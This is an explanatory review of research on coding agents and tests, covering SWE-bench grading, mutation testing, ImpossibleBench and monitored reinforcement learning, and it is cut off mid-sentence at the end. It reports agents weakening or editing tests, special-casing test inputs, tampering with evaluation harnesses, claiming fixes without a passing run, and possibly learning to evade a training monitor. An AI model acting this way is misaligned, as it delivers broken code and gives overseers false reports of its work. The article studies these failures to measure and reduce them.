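# Coding Agents and Their Own Tests: Hidden Test Suites, Weak Verification and Long Sessions

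## Tests, graders and what a coding agent can see

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it declares a task finished. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are commercial examples. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and memory. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Robbes and colleagues in which between 22% and 29% of some 128,000 active GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in February 2026.

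Much of the trust in coding agents depends on tests, which are small programs that run part of a larger one and report a pass or a failure. Agents run tests, often ones they wrote themselves, to find out whether an edit worked. Evaluators also use tests to decide whether the finished work counts as correct. This raises the questions of whether an agent works differently when it can see the tests that will score it, and whether it gets worse at checking its own work as a session goes on.

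### From issue to score

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that many coding evaluations still follow. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files, then ran the tests before and after each human fix. They kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The human fix serves as the reference solution, a known correct program that shows the tests can be passed.

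A small invented case makes the steps easier to follow. A shop charges a fee of 5%, in whole cents, rounded to the nearest cent. Its code contains this function:

```
def fee(amount):              # amount in cents
    return amount * 5 // 100
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder, so the function always rounds down. Someone files an issue saying that the fee on a sale of 1,999 cents comes out as 99 cents but should be 100, because 5% of 1,999 is 99.95.

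The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before any fix. It searches the repository, opens the relevant file, perhaps writes a short script to reproduce the reported problem, and then edits the code. A correct repair adds half the divisor before dividing: `(amount * 5 + 50) // 100`. The agent runs some tests, reads the output, edits again if something failed, and submits. Its trajectory is the ordered record of its messages, actions and tool outputs.

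Everything the agent reads takes up room in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). SWE-bench repositories average 438,000 lines of code, so an agent reads selectively, but file contents, test output and abandoned attempts still accumulate. When room runs short, a scaffold may replace earlier parts of the session with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary can leave out a requirement or an earlier test failure, which is one reason checking might get worse in long sessions.

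After the agent submits its work, a program called the grader decides whether it passes. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), the grader applies the agent's changes and the human contributor's test changes to the original repository, then runs the test files that the contributor modified. For the shop, one test might check that `fee(1999)` equals 100; it failed on the old code and must now pass. Another might check that `fee(2000)` equals 100; it passed before and must still pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls these two groups of tests FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS, and a task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 tests per task that check earlier behaviour.

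Real tasks can be almost as small as the shop's. In one that OpenAI gives as a good example, a function in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test calls the function on that input and compares the result with the correct expression. Later benchmarks have kept this scheme. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists successors for Java, for visual interfaces and for longer tasks, and OpenAI says that SWE-Bench Pro also combines new tests with checks that old behaviour still works.

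A coding agent can read or run visible tests while it works, but it never sees the hidden tests that the grader uses for scoring. On SWE-bench, the fail-to-pass tests came with the human fix, so the agent's copy of the repository lacks them. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that the pass-to-pass tests come from the repository's own suite. The agent can therefore often find and run versions of them, but it doesn't know which ones will count.

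Researchers hide scoring tests because an agent that can read them can fit its code to the inputs they contain and neglect the rule they are meant to check. To look for this, researchers can score one program on both the visible and hidden tests and take the difference in pass rates, called the visible-hidden gap. Agents may still suspect that hidden tests exist, and the tests may not be secret, since the projects are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports, among other flaws, that models could reproduce some human fixes from memory. On one task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

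### What a test can catch

A test needs a test oracle: whatever determines the correct result for a given input. For the shop the oracle is the rounding rule, which a person can apply by hand to get 100. The oracle usually enters the test as an assertion, a statement that fails unless a stated condition holds. Here are three tests for the fee function, all with the same input:

```
def test_runs():
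    fee(1999)

def test_close():
    assert abs(fee(1999) - 100) <= 5

def test_exact():
    assert fee(1999) == 100
```

On the faulty function, which returns 99, `test_runs` passes because nothing crashes, and `test_close` passes because 99 is within five cents of 100. Only `test_exact` fails and catches the bug. All three tests execute every line of the function, so they would get the same score in a coverage report, which counts the lines that tests execute. Milanese and colleagues point out that a test without an oracle can fail only if the code throws an exception.

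Mutation testing puts a number on the difference. The tester plants small faults in a working program, one at a time, and counts how many the tests detect. If *V* is the set of valid planted faults and *K* the set of those that the tests detect, the mutation score is |*K*| / |*V*|. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, plant up to 120 faults per project, discard those that do not compile, and count a fault as detected when a test fails, hangs or crashes. The faults go into the repaired function, because a test's failure is informative only if the test passes on the unaltered program. Four faults in `(amount * 5 + 50) // 100` give these results:

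| Planted fault | Value of `fee(1999)` | `test_runs` | `test_close` | `test_exact` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `100` becomes `0` | crash | detects | detects | detects |
| `*` becomes `+` | 20 | misses | detects | detects |
| `50` becomes `0` (the original bug) | 99 | misses | misses | detects |
| `50` becomes `99` (always rounds up) | 100 | misses | misses | misses |
| Mutation score | | 1/4 = 25% | 2/4 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% |

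Even the exact assertion misses the last fault, because 99.95 rounds up under either rule. Testing that `fee(1001)` equals 50 would catch it, since 5% of 1,001 is 50.05 and the faulty version returns 51, but that test would pass on the shop's original buggy code. How much a test catches depends on its input as well as the form of its assertion. The imagined grader has the same weakness, because a submission that always rounds up would return 100 for both 1,999 and 2,000 and score as a full success.

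A mutation score below 100% does not always mean the test suite is weak. Changing `50` to `51` in the repaired function does not change the result for any whole number of cents, so no test on such amounts could detect it. Testers call such a change an equivalent mutant, and *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to screen out many of them.

A cruder check is to remove the function's code or stub it out, which means replacing it with a placeholder that does nothing. A test that still passes is vacuous. For Python, Pasternak and colleagues use a placeholder that returns the empty value `None`. `test_runs` still passes with this placeholder, so it is vacuous, even though it scored 25% on mutation testing by detecting a crash. The other two tests fail. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, has a realistic example. Its reference tests delete messages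 from a mailbox and check that the number left drops from three to one, so they fail if the function does nothing. The agent's tests ran the function but would pass whether or not it worked.

### Six ways for checking to weaken

An agent's checking can weaken in several places, and a study that measures one of them can miss the rest.

Some coding agents rarely write new tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models near the top of a SWE-bench leaderboard in December 2025 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a subset that software developers had screened. GPT-5.2 wrote at least one new test file on 2.4% of tasks, the lowest share, and MiniMax M2 did so on 98.6%, the highest. But GPT-5.2 solved more of the tasks, 71.8% against 61.0%. A low count of new test files is poor evidence of careless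 work, because an agent can also run the project's existing tests or type a quick check at the command line.

An agent may write as many tests as before but with weaker assertions, for example by replacing `test_exact` with `test_close`. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, sort test code into eight categories, ranging from no assertion, through checks that a result exists, to comparisons with an expected value and combinations of strong checks. The categories describe only the form of a test. If an agent ran the buggy function, saw 99 and wrote `assert fee(1999) == 99`, the test would fall in a strong category even though it would fail once the bug was fixed. Chen and colleagues found that, in the five models that wrote enough test files to analyse, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions. A printed value checks nothing unless the model reads it and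 judges it correctly.

A coding agent may edit tests that already exist. Test weakening is any change that makes a suite accept more wrong programs, such as loosening, skipping or deleting a check. Some edits are legitimate. If the shop's repository had contained a test expecting 99, for example, a correct repair would have had to change it. Milanese and colleagues counted the crudest form of weakening, in which a modified test loses its last explicit assertion, in Java projects. This happened to 0.79% of the tests modified in contributions with detectable agent involvement and to 0.49% in other contributions, and the losses were concentrated in a few projects. Some of these changes may be harmless because they only move the check into a helper function. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data do not establish whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

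A coding agent may run its tests less often, or stop running them before its last edit, so that the earlier passing results apply only to an older version of the code. But the number of test runs is hard to interpret. Among attempts that created test files, Chen and colleagues recorded an average of 6.45 test-running actions on unsolved tasks and 4.82 on solved ones. Agents probably ran more tests on the unsolved tasks because they had more trouble with them, so a raw count reflects both how careful the agent was and how difficult it found the task.

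A coding agent may see a test fail and carry on, for example by dismissing the test as unrelated to the task. This is sometimes right, since OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench found that some tests failed regardless of the solution because of how the environment was set up. An agent would get stuck on such tests if it never dismissed a failure, but if it dismisses failures too easily, it submits broken code.

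Finally, an agent may claim success without a passing run. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) documents a case in Django, a web framework. A small model, Devstral Small 2, edited a function that the test runner calls at startup and used a name it had not imported. Both requested test suites stopped before reaching the relevant test, so neither showed whether the edit worked. The agent still reported a fix. Three runs with another small model hit the same obstruction and ended without claiming one. Because the failure was seen in one run on one issue, the case shows that it can occur but not how often.

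### Inability, haste and gaming

An agent might leave a weak test such as `test_close` in the repository for different reasons. It may have been unable to work out the rounding rule, so it allowed some tolerance. It may have been able to work out the answer but settled for a rough check. Or it may have written the exact test first, seen it fail, and widened the tolerance until the suite passed so that it could report success. The last is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended task. The term also covers behaviour that a model learns in training. Zhu and colleagues reward a model for the quality of its assertions, but cap that part of the reward so that the model cannot gain by piling up assertions.

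All three histories leave an identical file. A trajectory reveals more. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 trajectories in which Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote tests for 225 projects:

- In 15.3% they found evidence that the agent had left relevant source code unread or had knowingly skipped something it could have tested.
- In 11.1% the final suite kept a faulty oracle. Some of these tests preserved behaviour that the agent had itself recognised as wrong, and others had assertions so weakened that they no longer established the intended property.
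- In 55.7% there was no recorded attempt to measure coverage. The agent ran and repaired its tests without finding out which parts of the program they left untouched.

Leaving files unread looks more like haste than inability. The errors the agent recognised are harder to classify. An agent told to write tests for existing code may have thought its job was to record what the code does, including its bugs, which is quite different from gaming a score. Telling these explanations apart usually requires an experiment that keeps the task the same and changes one condition, such as whether the agent can read the tests that will score it.

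## Why visible tests mislead and why an agent's own tests can share its errors

A program that always rounds the shop's fee up passes both of the imagined grader's tests. An agent that keeps editing until its tests pass may stop at a program like that without intending to cheat. How often this happens depends on how many of the agent's attempts are correct and how many of the wrong ones pass the tests.

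### What a pass is worth

Suppose, for illustration only, that 20% of candidate programs are correct, that every correct program passes the visible tests, and that a wrong program passes 10% of the time. Of 100 candidates, 20 correct programs and 8 wrong ones pass, so the chance that a passing program is correct is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.20 / 0.28 ≈ 71%

Now suppose the agent adapts its code to the visible tests until half of its wrong programs pass. The chance that a passing program is correct falls to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40), or about 33%, while the pass rate on the visible tests rises from 28% to 60%. If the hidden tests were always accurate, their pass rate would stay at 20%, and the visible-hidden gap would widen from 8 to 40 percentage points.

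More attempts do not solve this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a general formula for a system that generates *N* candidates and submits one at random from those that pass. Let *p* be the chance that a candidate is correct, *τ* the chance that a correct candidate passes, and *f* the chance that a wrong one passes. A candidate is both correct and passing with probability *a* = *τp*, and it passes with probability *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*). The chance of submitting a correct program is then

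(*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first factor is the share of passing programs that are correct, and the second is the chance that at least one candidate passes. Because the second approaches 1 as *N* grows, the first sets a ceiling on the success rate. When wrong programs pass 10% of the time, the ceiling is 71%, and the system submits a correct program 20% of the time with one attempt, 58% with five and 69% with ten. When wrong programs pass half the time, the ceiling is 33%, and five attempts come within half a percentage point of it.

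The formula assumes that attempts on the same task are independent, but a coding agent reads the failure message before it tries again. The agent can do better than the formula predicts if the message helps it find the bug, or worse if the message helps it fit the code to the test.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, estimated this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems that also have much larger test suites. They used the original tests to accept or reject each program and the larger suites to determine whether it was correct. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some weak models, the ceiling was below what GPT-4o achieved in a single attempt. When wrong submissions carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer.

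Iyengar measured *f*, the share of wrong programs that pass. On HumanEval it rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured a different rate, which moves in the opposite direction. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and its *f* is 2%, wrong programs make up 15% of its passes. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and its *f* is 30%, they make up only 3%. The strong model's passes are therefore more trustworthy, even though each of its wrong programs is fifteen times as likely to pass. Its remaining mistakes probably affect only unusual inputs, which small test suites tend to omit. These models are old, but the trend is a reason to measure *f* again for each new one.

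Training against tests is one way an agent could adapt to them, but neither study did this. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately flawed checks. The task was to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, rather than to write code, and the researchers could compute the correct reasons exactly. One flawed check tested only whether the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant extra reasons. After training on that check, the model scored 0.940 on it, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact check instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

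The flawed check did damage in all ten repeat runs, but the size of the loss varied and was clearly larger than statistical noise in only seven. Other flawed checks did no harm because they still ranked better explanations above worse ones. By analogy, a lenient test suite should do the most damage when it accepts a kind of wrong program that the model can easily learn to write.

### When code and tests share a mistake

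Tests written by someone else at least come from a separate reading of the task, but an agent's own tests may repeat its misreading. Suppose, again for illustration, that an agent's code misreads the specification on 10% of tasks. If an independent tester makes the same mistake 10% of the time, the error goes undetected on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of tasks. If the same model writes the tests and repeats its misreading 80% of the time, that rises to 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%. For example, an agent that took the shop's rule to mean "round up" would write code that returns 51 for a sale of 1,001 cents and a test that expects 51.

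Errors are hard to keep independent even when different people write the code. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed versions of one program failed together more often than independent errors would explain. A small number of fault types accounted for most of these shared failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the result partly to ambiguous specifications that different programmers read in the same way. The 1% figure is therefore optimistic wherever a specification is likely to be misread in a particular way.

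Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing faulty code weakens the tests a model then writes. They had five models, among them GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write short Python programs, and kept wrong programs whose faults were hard to expose. The models wrote tests either in a conversation where the faulty program appeared as their own earlier reply or in a fresh conversation with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written with the faulty program in the conversation detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone.

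Coverage and the number of tests did not explain the difference. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than tests written by models that had seen the code, yet they caught more faults. The likely reason is that models that had seen the code tested it on inputs that triggered the fault but then asserted the wrong answer. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which a model treats a bug as intended behaviour and writes a test that expects it. Asking models to reason step by step or to review their own tests did not close the gap that Konstantinou and colleagues found.

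Even the tests written from the description missed 75% of the faults. Some may have repeated the misreading, while others may have lacked the right input or a precise assertion. A fresh conversation removes the influence of the faulty code, but the same model still interprets the task. The experiment used small models, short tasks and faults chosen to be difficult, so its rates may not carry over to the strongest agents in large repositories. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also reports low detection of faults in model-written code, about 30% at most, even with inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit specification.

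Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed eight language models' verdicts on answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were marked as correct by at least six of the models. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one left the share of correct submissions almost unchanged. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions where the models' errors overlapped less, the same change raised that share by up to 4.8 percentage points.

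*ReqEvolve* (2026), which describes a system that generates both tests and code, calls the danger of using one model for both "collusion risk". But an agent can make the same error in its tests and its code even when it is trying its best.

### When a passing suite earns the reward

Incentives create a separate problem. When `test_exact` fails, an agent can fix the shop's rounding or loosen the test. Either edit makes the suite pass, so an evaluator who looks only at that suite gives both the same score.

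Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If repairing the code worked on one attempt in five and loosening the test worked nearly every time (again, invented figures), loosening the test would earn the reward about five times as often. The difference is greatest on hard tasks, where repairs rarely work.

When hidden tests decide the result, an agent gains nothing by weakening its own tests, but it could still look up a published fix or interfere with the program that runs the hidden ones. A pass alone rarely shows how the agent achieved it, so ImpossibleBench uses tests that contradict the written task, which an honest solution will fail.

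### The case against a single reward

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that no single reward is enough to keep improving coding agents. People who ask for a program often can't state everything they want until they see a result they dislike, so any check captures only part of their intent. Training then pushes the model towards whatever satisfies the check, and a more capable model finds more ways to satisfy it without doing what the person wanted.

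The team judges a reward by whether it is scalable (cheap enough to produce for training), faithful (reflecting what the user wanted) and robust (still faithful when a capable model optimises against it). It considers unit tests scalable and fairly robust, but finds that they cover only a small part of what the user wanted. It considers language models acting as judges scalable and faithful, but finds that a stronger model learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers are, in its view, faithful and robust but too slow and expensive. The team concludes that developers need to combine several checks and keep rebuilding them as the model improves.

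The team also cites Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. This rules out a perfect general checker, but a very good check of one particular program is still possible.

The team's own findings are in tension with the description of tests as fairly robust. The model Qwen-Turbo tried to repair real repositories, and an automated review sorted suspect behaviour in its runs into seven classes. Of all runs, 60.0% passed.

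| Class of behaviour | What it covers | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | Code specialised to visible inputs, names or expected strings | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Repository-history mining | Searching the project's past versions for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Choosing edits by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
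| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changing test selection, settings or time limits | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| External fix lookup | Searching outside sources for information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Obtaining the existing fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Test-oracle tampering | Changing assertions, expected outputs or skip markers | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Tampering and overfitting were associated with below-average pass rates. The team had already removed later commits from project histories and cut network access for tasks that did not need it, and it interprets the low pass rates as a sign that such precautions work. But agents may tamper mostly on tasks they are already failing, which would produce low pass rates even if tampering helped. The correlations are also weak, with none above 0.113 in absolute value.

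The classes are also broad. In the published example of test-oracle tampering, an agent added a new file to Django's test directory to reproduce a bug, even though it had noted an instruction to leave the tests alone. It did not loosen any existing check. The example of visible-test overfitting is more troubling, because the agent noticed which settings the visible tests of a date library used and added a condition to its code to suit them. The 30% figure is therefore a rate of behaviour that could lead to an undeserved pass, not of deliberate cheating.

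The team next added a monitor to reinforcement learning. The monitor logged each run's commands, network access and edits, compared them with a list of suspect patterns, and lowered the reward when any matched. Between training stages, a reviewing agent examined samples of runs and added any new shortcuts it found to the list.

On average across three versions of SWE-bench, passes that triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% of runs to 0.56%, while passes that did not trigger it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Total passes fell from about 69% to 61%, so someone who saw only the test results would have concluded that monitoring made the model worse. However, the same monitor determined which passes were clean, so any pass that used a shortcut it missed was counted as clean. The training may have taught the model to evade the monitor as well as to take fewer shortcuts.

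*The Verification Horizon* reports experiments with three other rewards:

- For web pages, a language model that judged source code and screenshots could be fooled by length, and training against it produced increasingly long code. A judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this problem and led to better test scores.
- For everyday programming, the team extracted approval and rejection from engineers' replies to a coding assistant. After the opening request, 20.0% of replies were negative and 3.5% positive. Training that used these signals solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, against 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.
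- For whole projects built from a written specification, another agent inspected and scored the finished code. Fine-tuning on work it approved gave a benchmark score of 23.52, against 21.61 for a random sample of the same size. Using all the unfiltered work, about twice as much, gave 24.75.

The evaluating agent had some of the same weaknesses as agents that check their own work. It often read the code without running it, or wrote tests too simple to expose bugs. Sometimes it repaired the code before scoring it, or made excuses for failing tests. It picked the best of up to four candidates 57.9% of the time at first and 67.4% after several rounds of improvements to its instructions, but a longer list of rules brought the rate back down to 59.6%.

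These experiments give good reason to combine checks, though none compares a full combination with the best single reward on the same tasks. The team also makes a stronger claim, that sustained training on an imperfect objective inevitably leads to reward hacking. Arunkumar and colleagues found that some flawed checks did no harm, which is evidence against the general claim, but they trained a small model for only 150 steps.

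### Five explanations for decline in long sessions

An agent may also check its work less carefully as a session goes on for many hours. At least five causes could explain such a decline, and they lead to different predictions.

An agent told at the start to run the full test suite before submitting may give that instruction little weight after reading 200,000 tokens of code and test output. If so, checking should weaken as text accumulates, even if the text is irrelevant and every task is easy, and repeating the instruction should restore it. Compaction should help if the summary keeps the instruction and do harm if it drops it. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, adding the task description when the code was already in view raised fault detection by only 1.9 percentage points. This is evidence that code competes with instructions, but the conversations were too short to show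 whether length weakens them.

Repeated failure may make shortcuts more attractive. After ten failed repairs, an agent has reason to expect an eleventh failure, whereas loosening the test would make it pass immediately. If so, checking should get worse as recent failures accumulate, regardless of how many tokens the session has used. Even a short session on an impossible task would damage it, while a long run of easy successes would not.

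An agent may also imitate its own earlier shortcuts, because language models tend to continue patterns in their context. Skipping one test would then make the agent more likely to skip another. A researcher could test this by inserting a shortcut into one of two copies of a session history and letting the agent continue from both. If the agent imitates itself, it should take more shortcuts when continuing from the altered copy, even though length and difficulty are the same. Konstantinou and colleagues similarly put a faulty program into the model's earlier reply, and the later tests tended to repeat the program's errors. This makes imitation plausible, but repeating an honest mistake is different from repeating a shortcut.

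An agent that can see how many tokens, steps or minutes remain may also check its work less as the limit approaches because it is hurrying to finish. If so, an agent that learns it has 5% of its budget left should check less than one with an identical history that learns it has 50% left. Checking should recover if the user extends the limit, and an agent with no information about its budget should not check less as the limit approaches.

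The later work may instead be harder. Suppose the share of programs that are correct falls from 60% early in a project to 20% later, while wrong programs pass 10% of the time throughout. The chance that a passing program is correct then drops from 94% to 71%, even though the agent tests just as carefully. Stroebl and colleagues saw a similar pattern in short problems, where the ones that needed more attempts tended to be harder and produced more false passes. If difficulty is the whole explanation, a fresh agent given only the late task should do as badly as one that reached it after hours of work, and shuffling the order of the tasks should remove the decline.

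In an ordinary long session, the text, the failures and shortcuts, and the share of the budget used all grow together, and the hardest parts of a project may come last. Any of the five explanations, or several at once, could therefore account for a downward trend in the records. To separate them, researchers have to give agents the same task after different histories.

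## Experiments that change test access, instructions and pressure

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to separate gaming from ordinary mistakes. They altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, told agents that the description took priority, and counted every pass as cheating. The ideal score is zero, but a low score can mean either that an agent followed the description or that it was too bad at programming to find a way to pass the altered tests.

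### Tests that contradict the task

The benchmark has two variants. The one-off variant changes a single expected value, so the shop's fee test `assert fee(1999) == 100` might become `assert fee(1999) == 101`. The conflicting variant keeps the original assertion and adds a copy with a different expected value, so no ordinary function can pass both.

The conflicting variant gives clearer evidence because no reading of the issue can make two contradictory assertions true. By contrast, if an issue says only that the fee is too low, an agent might honestly take a test expecting 101 as a clarification of what the shop wants.

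Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For the SWE-bench Verified tasks, the researchers ran each altered suite on the human fix and on the untouched code, both of which should fail. They discarded the 8.8% of one-off and 3.4% of conflicting alterations that let either version pass. They also dropped tasks whose human fix did not work in their setup, which left 349 tasks in each variant. Another 103 tasks were hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. These had no reference solutions, so the researchers did not run the same check on them.

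The eight models were GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI; Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 from Anthropic; and Qwen3-Coder from Alibaba. By default, agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, and they received a report of the failed tests after each attempt. Their instructions were to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to edit tests or tailor their code to pass them. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 passed 49%.

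On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. The difference from SWE-bench may be due as much to the tools as to the tasks. On SWE-bench, agents had a command line and a file editor, while on LiveCodeBench the model could only submit code and could not edit the tests. When Zhong and colleagues gave models more tools, cheating usually became more common.

They sorted the passes on conflicting SWE-bench tasks into four kinds:

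- editing the tests
- returning an object that claims to equal whatever the test compares it with
- keeping track of earlier calls so that identical calls give different results
- recognising a particular test and giving it special treatment

GPT-5 and o3 used each kind in more than 14% of their passes. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs.

Some of those edits are hard to call cheating. One altered test, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, required a copied object to hold a different class from the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reasoned that this could not be right and reversed the assertion, which made the test correct. It disobeyed a plain instruction to leave the tests alone, and it should have reported the flaw, but it did not write bad code to get a pass. The benchmark counts this edit the same as code rigged to pass an incorrect test.

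Intent can be just as hard to judge when an agent changes the code. One Django task was to replace deprecated option names with new ones, but the altered test expected the old name to take precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the old name precedence and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse. A second model, assigned to look for cheating, accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86–89% of the passes on LiveCodeBench, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench.

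Agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. This counts against the idea that agents take shortcuts mainly because the programming is too hard for them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code, which takes longer to gain on a hard task.

### Hidden and read-only tests

Hiding the tests brought cheating on SWE-bench close to zero. Most of the few remaining passes came from code the agent had written to tolerate a wide range of expectations. But hiding the tests also lowered the pass rate on the unaltered tasks.

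This is partly because tests often contain requirements that the description leaves out. The shop's fee is 5% rounded to the nearest cent, which doesn't determine the fee on a sale of 1,010 cents, where 5% is exactly 50.5. Adding half the divisor before integer division gives 51, but Python's `round` function gives 50 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. A visible test could show the agent that the correct fee is 51. Without that test, the agent has to guess and may fail with a sensible program. It also loses the failure messages that would help it find ordinary bugs.

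However, the drop in the pass rate probably overstates the loss of honest work, because some of the passes that disappear when the tests are hidden were undeserved. Zhong and colleagues read some of the runs on unaltered tasks that their monitors had flagged, and found that most contained cheating, such as edited tests or special treatment of particular inputs.

Read-only tests were a compromise. Agents could see what the tests expected, but the grader restored the original files before scoring, so editing the tests didn't help. The pass rate on the unaltered tasks recovered. Cheating fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that relied on editing tests, but agents could still write code that handled particular tests as special cases.

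### Instructions, retries and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues also changed the instructions, the number of attempts and the ways in which a run could end:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose instructions to strictest | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Loose instructions to strictest | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
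| Loose instructions to strict | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Loose instructions to strict | Conflicting SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| One submission to several | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average of models | 33% | 38% |
| Adding an option to call for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Adding an option to call for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

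The researchers compared four sets of instructions on LiveCodeBench and forbade editing the tests in all of them. In the loosest set, they asked the model to follow the specification and pass all tests. In the next, they dropped the request to pass the tests. In the third, they asked the model to look critically at the tests and told it that a correct program mattered more than passing flawed ones. In the strictest, they told it to stop and explain any flaw, and not to shape its code to the tests.

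GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of tasks under both looser prompts, so they cheated even without an explicit request to pass the tests. The wording had no statistically significant effect on pass rates on the unaltered problems. Stricter wording reduced cheating much less on SWE-bench, so a prompt that works on short problems may not work in a large repository.

Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Cheating may have increased because repeated failure makes shortcuts more attractive, but it could also increase if models were equally willing to cheat on every attempt, since more attempts give them more chances to cheat successfully.

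The strict instructions told agents to stop when they found a flawed test, but the scaffold required them to complete a fixed number of turns and kept returning failed tests. The option to call for a human addressed this contradiction by letting an agent submit a set phrase to end the run at once. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, so much of its cheating seems to have depended on the lack of an accepted way to stop. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed far less, so its behaviour must have some other explanation.

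### Rates for models released in 2026

Anthropic has tested later models on its own impossible coding tasks and published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its releases. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of one of these cards, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of the tasks without special instructions and 37.5% when the prompt told it not to, while the rates for Claude Mythos Preview were 37.5% and 20.0%. A summary on the technology site allthings.how lists rates of 45% and 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

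The tasks differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so the percentages can't show whether Anthropic's models have improved since 2025. They suggest that Opus 4.7 obeys an explicit prohibition better than Opus 4.6, even though the two models cheat equally often without one. But on impossible tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated more often under the prompt against cheating (31.6%) than under a neutral prompt (24.0%).

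These models are no longer Anthropic's newest either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September 2026, and its *Announcements* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

### Tests that are wrong by accident

Nobody running a real project would demand that a fee be both 100 and 101, so agents in all these tasks might treat such demands as puzzles or as signs that someone is testing them. Real test suites do contain errors, though, and Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, used nine contest problems whose faults nobody had planted. They came from EvilGenie, a benchmark that makes cheating easy in order to study it. In most of the nine, the checker accepted only one answer where the problem allowed several. In another, a reference answer contained a zero although the problem called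 for positive integers.

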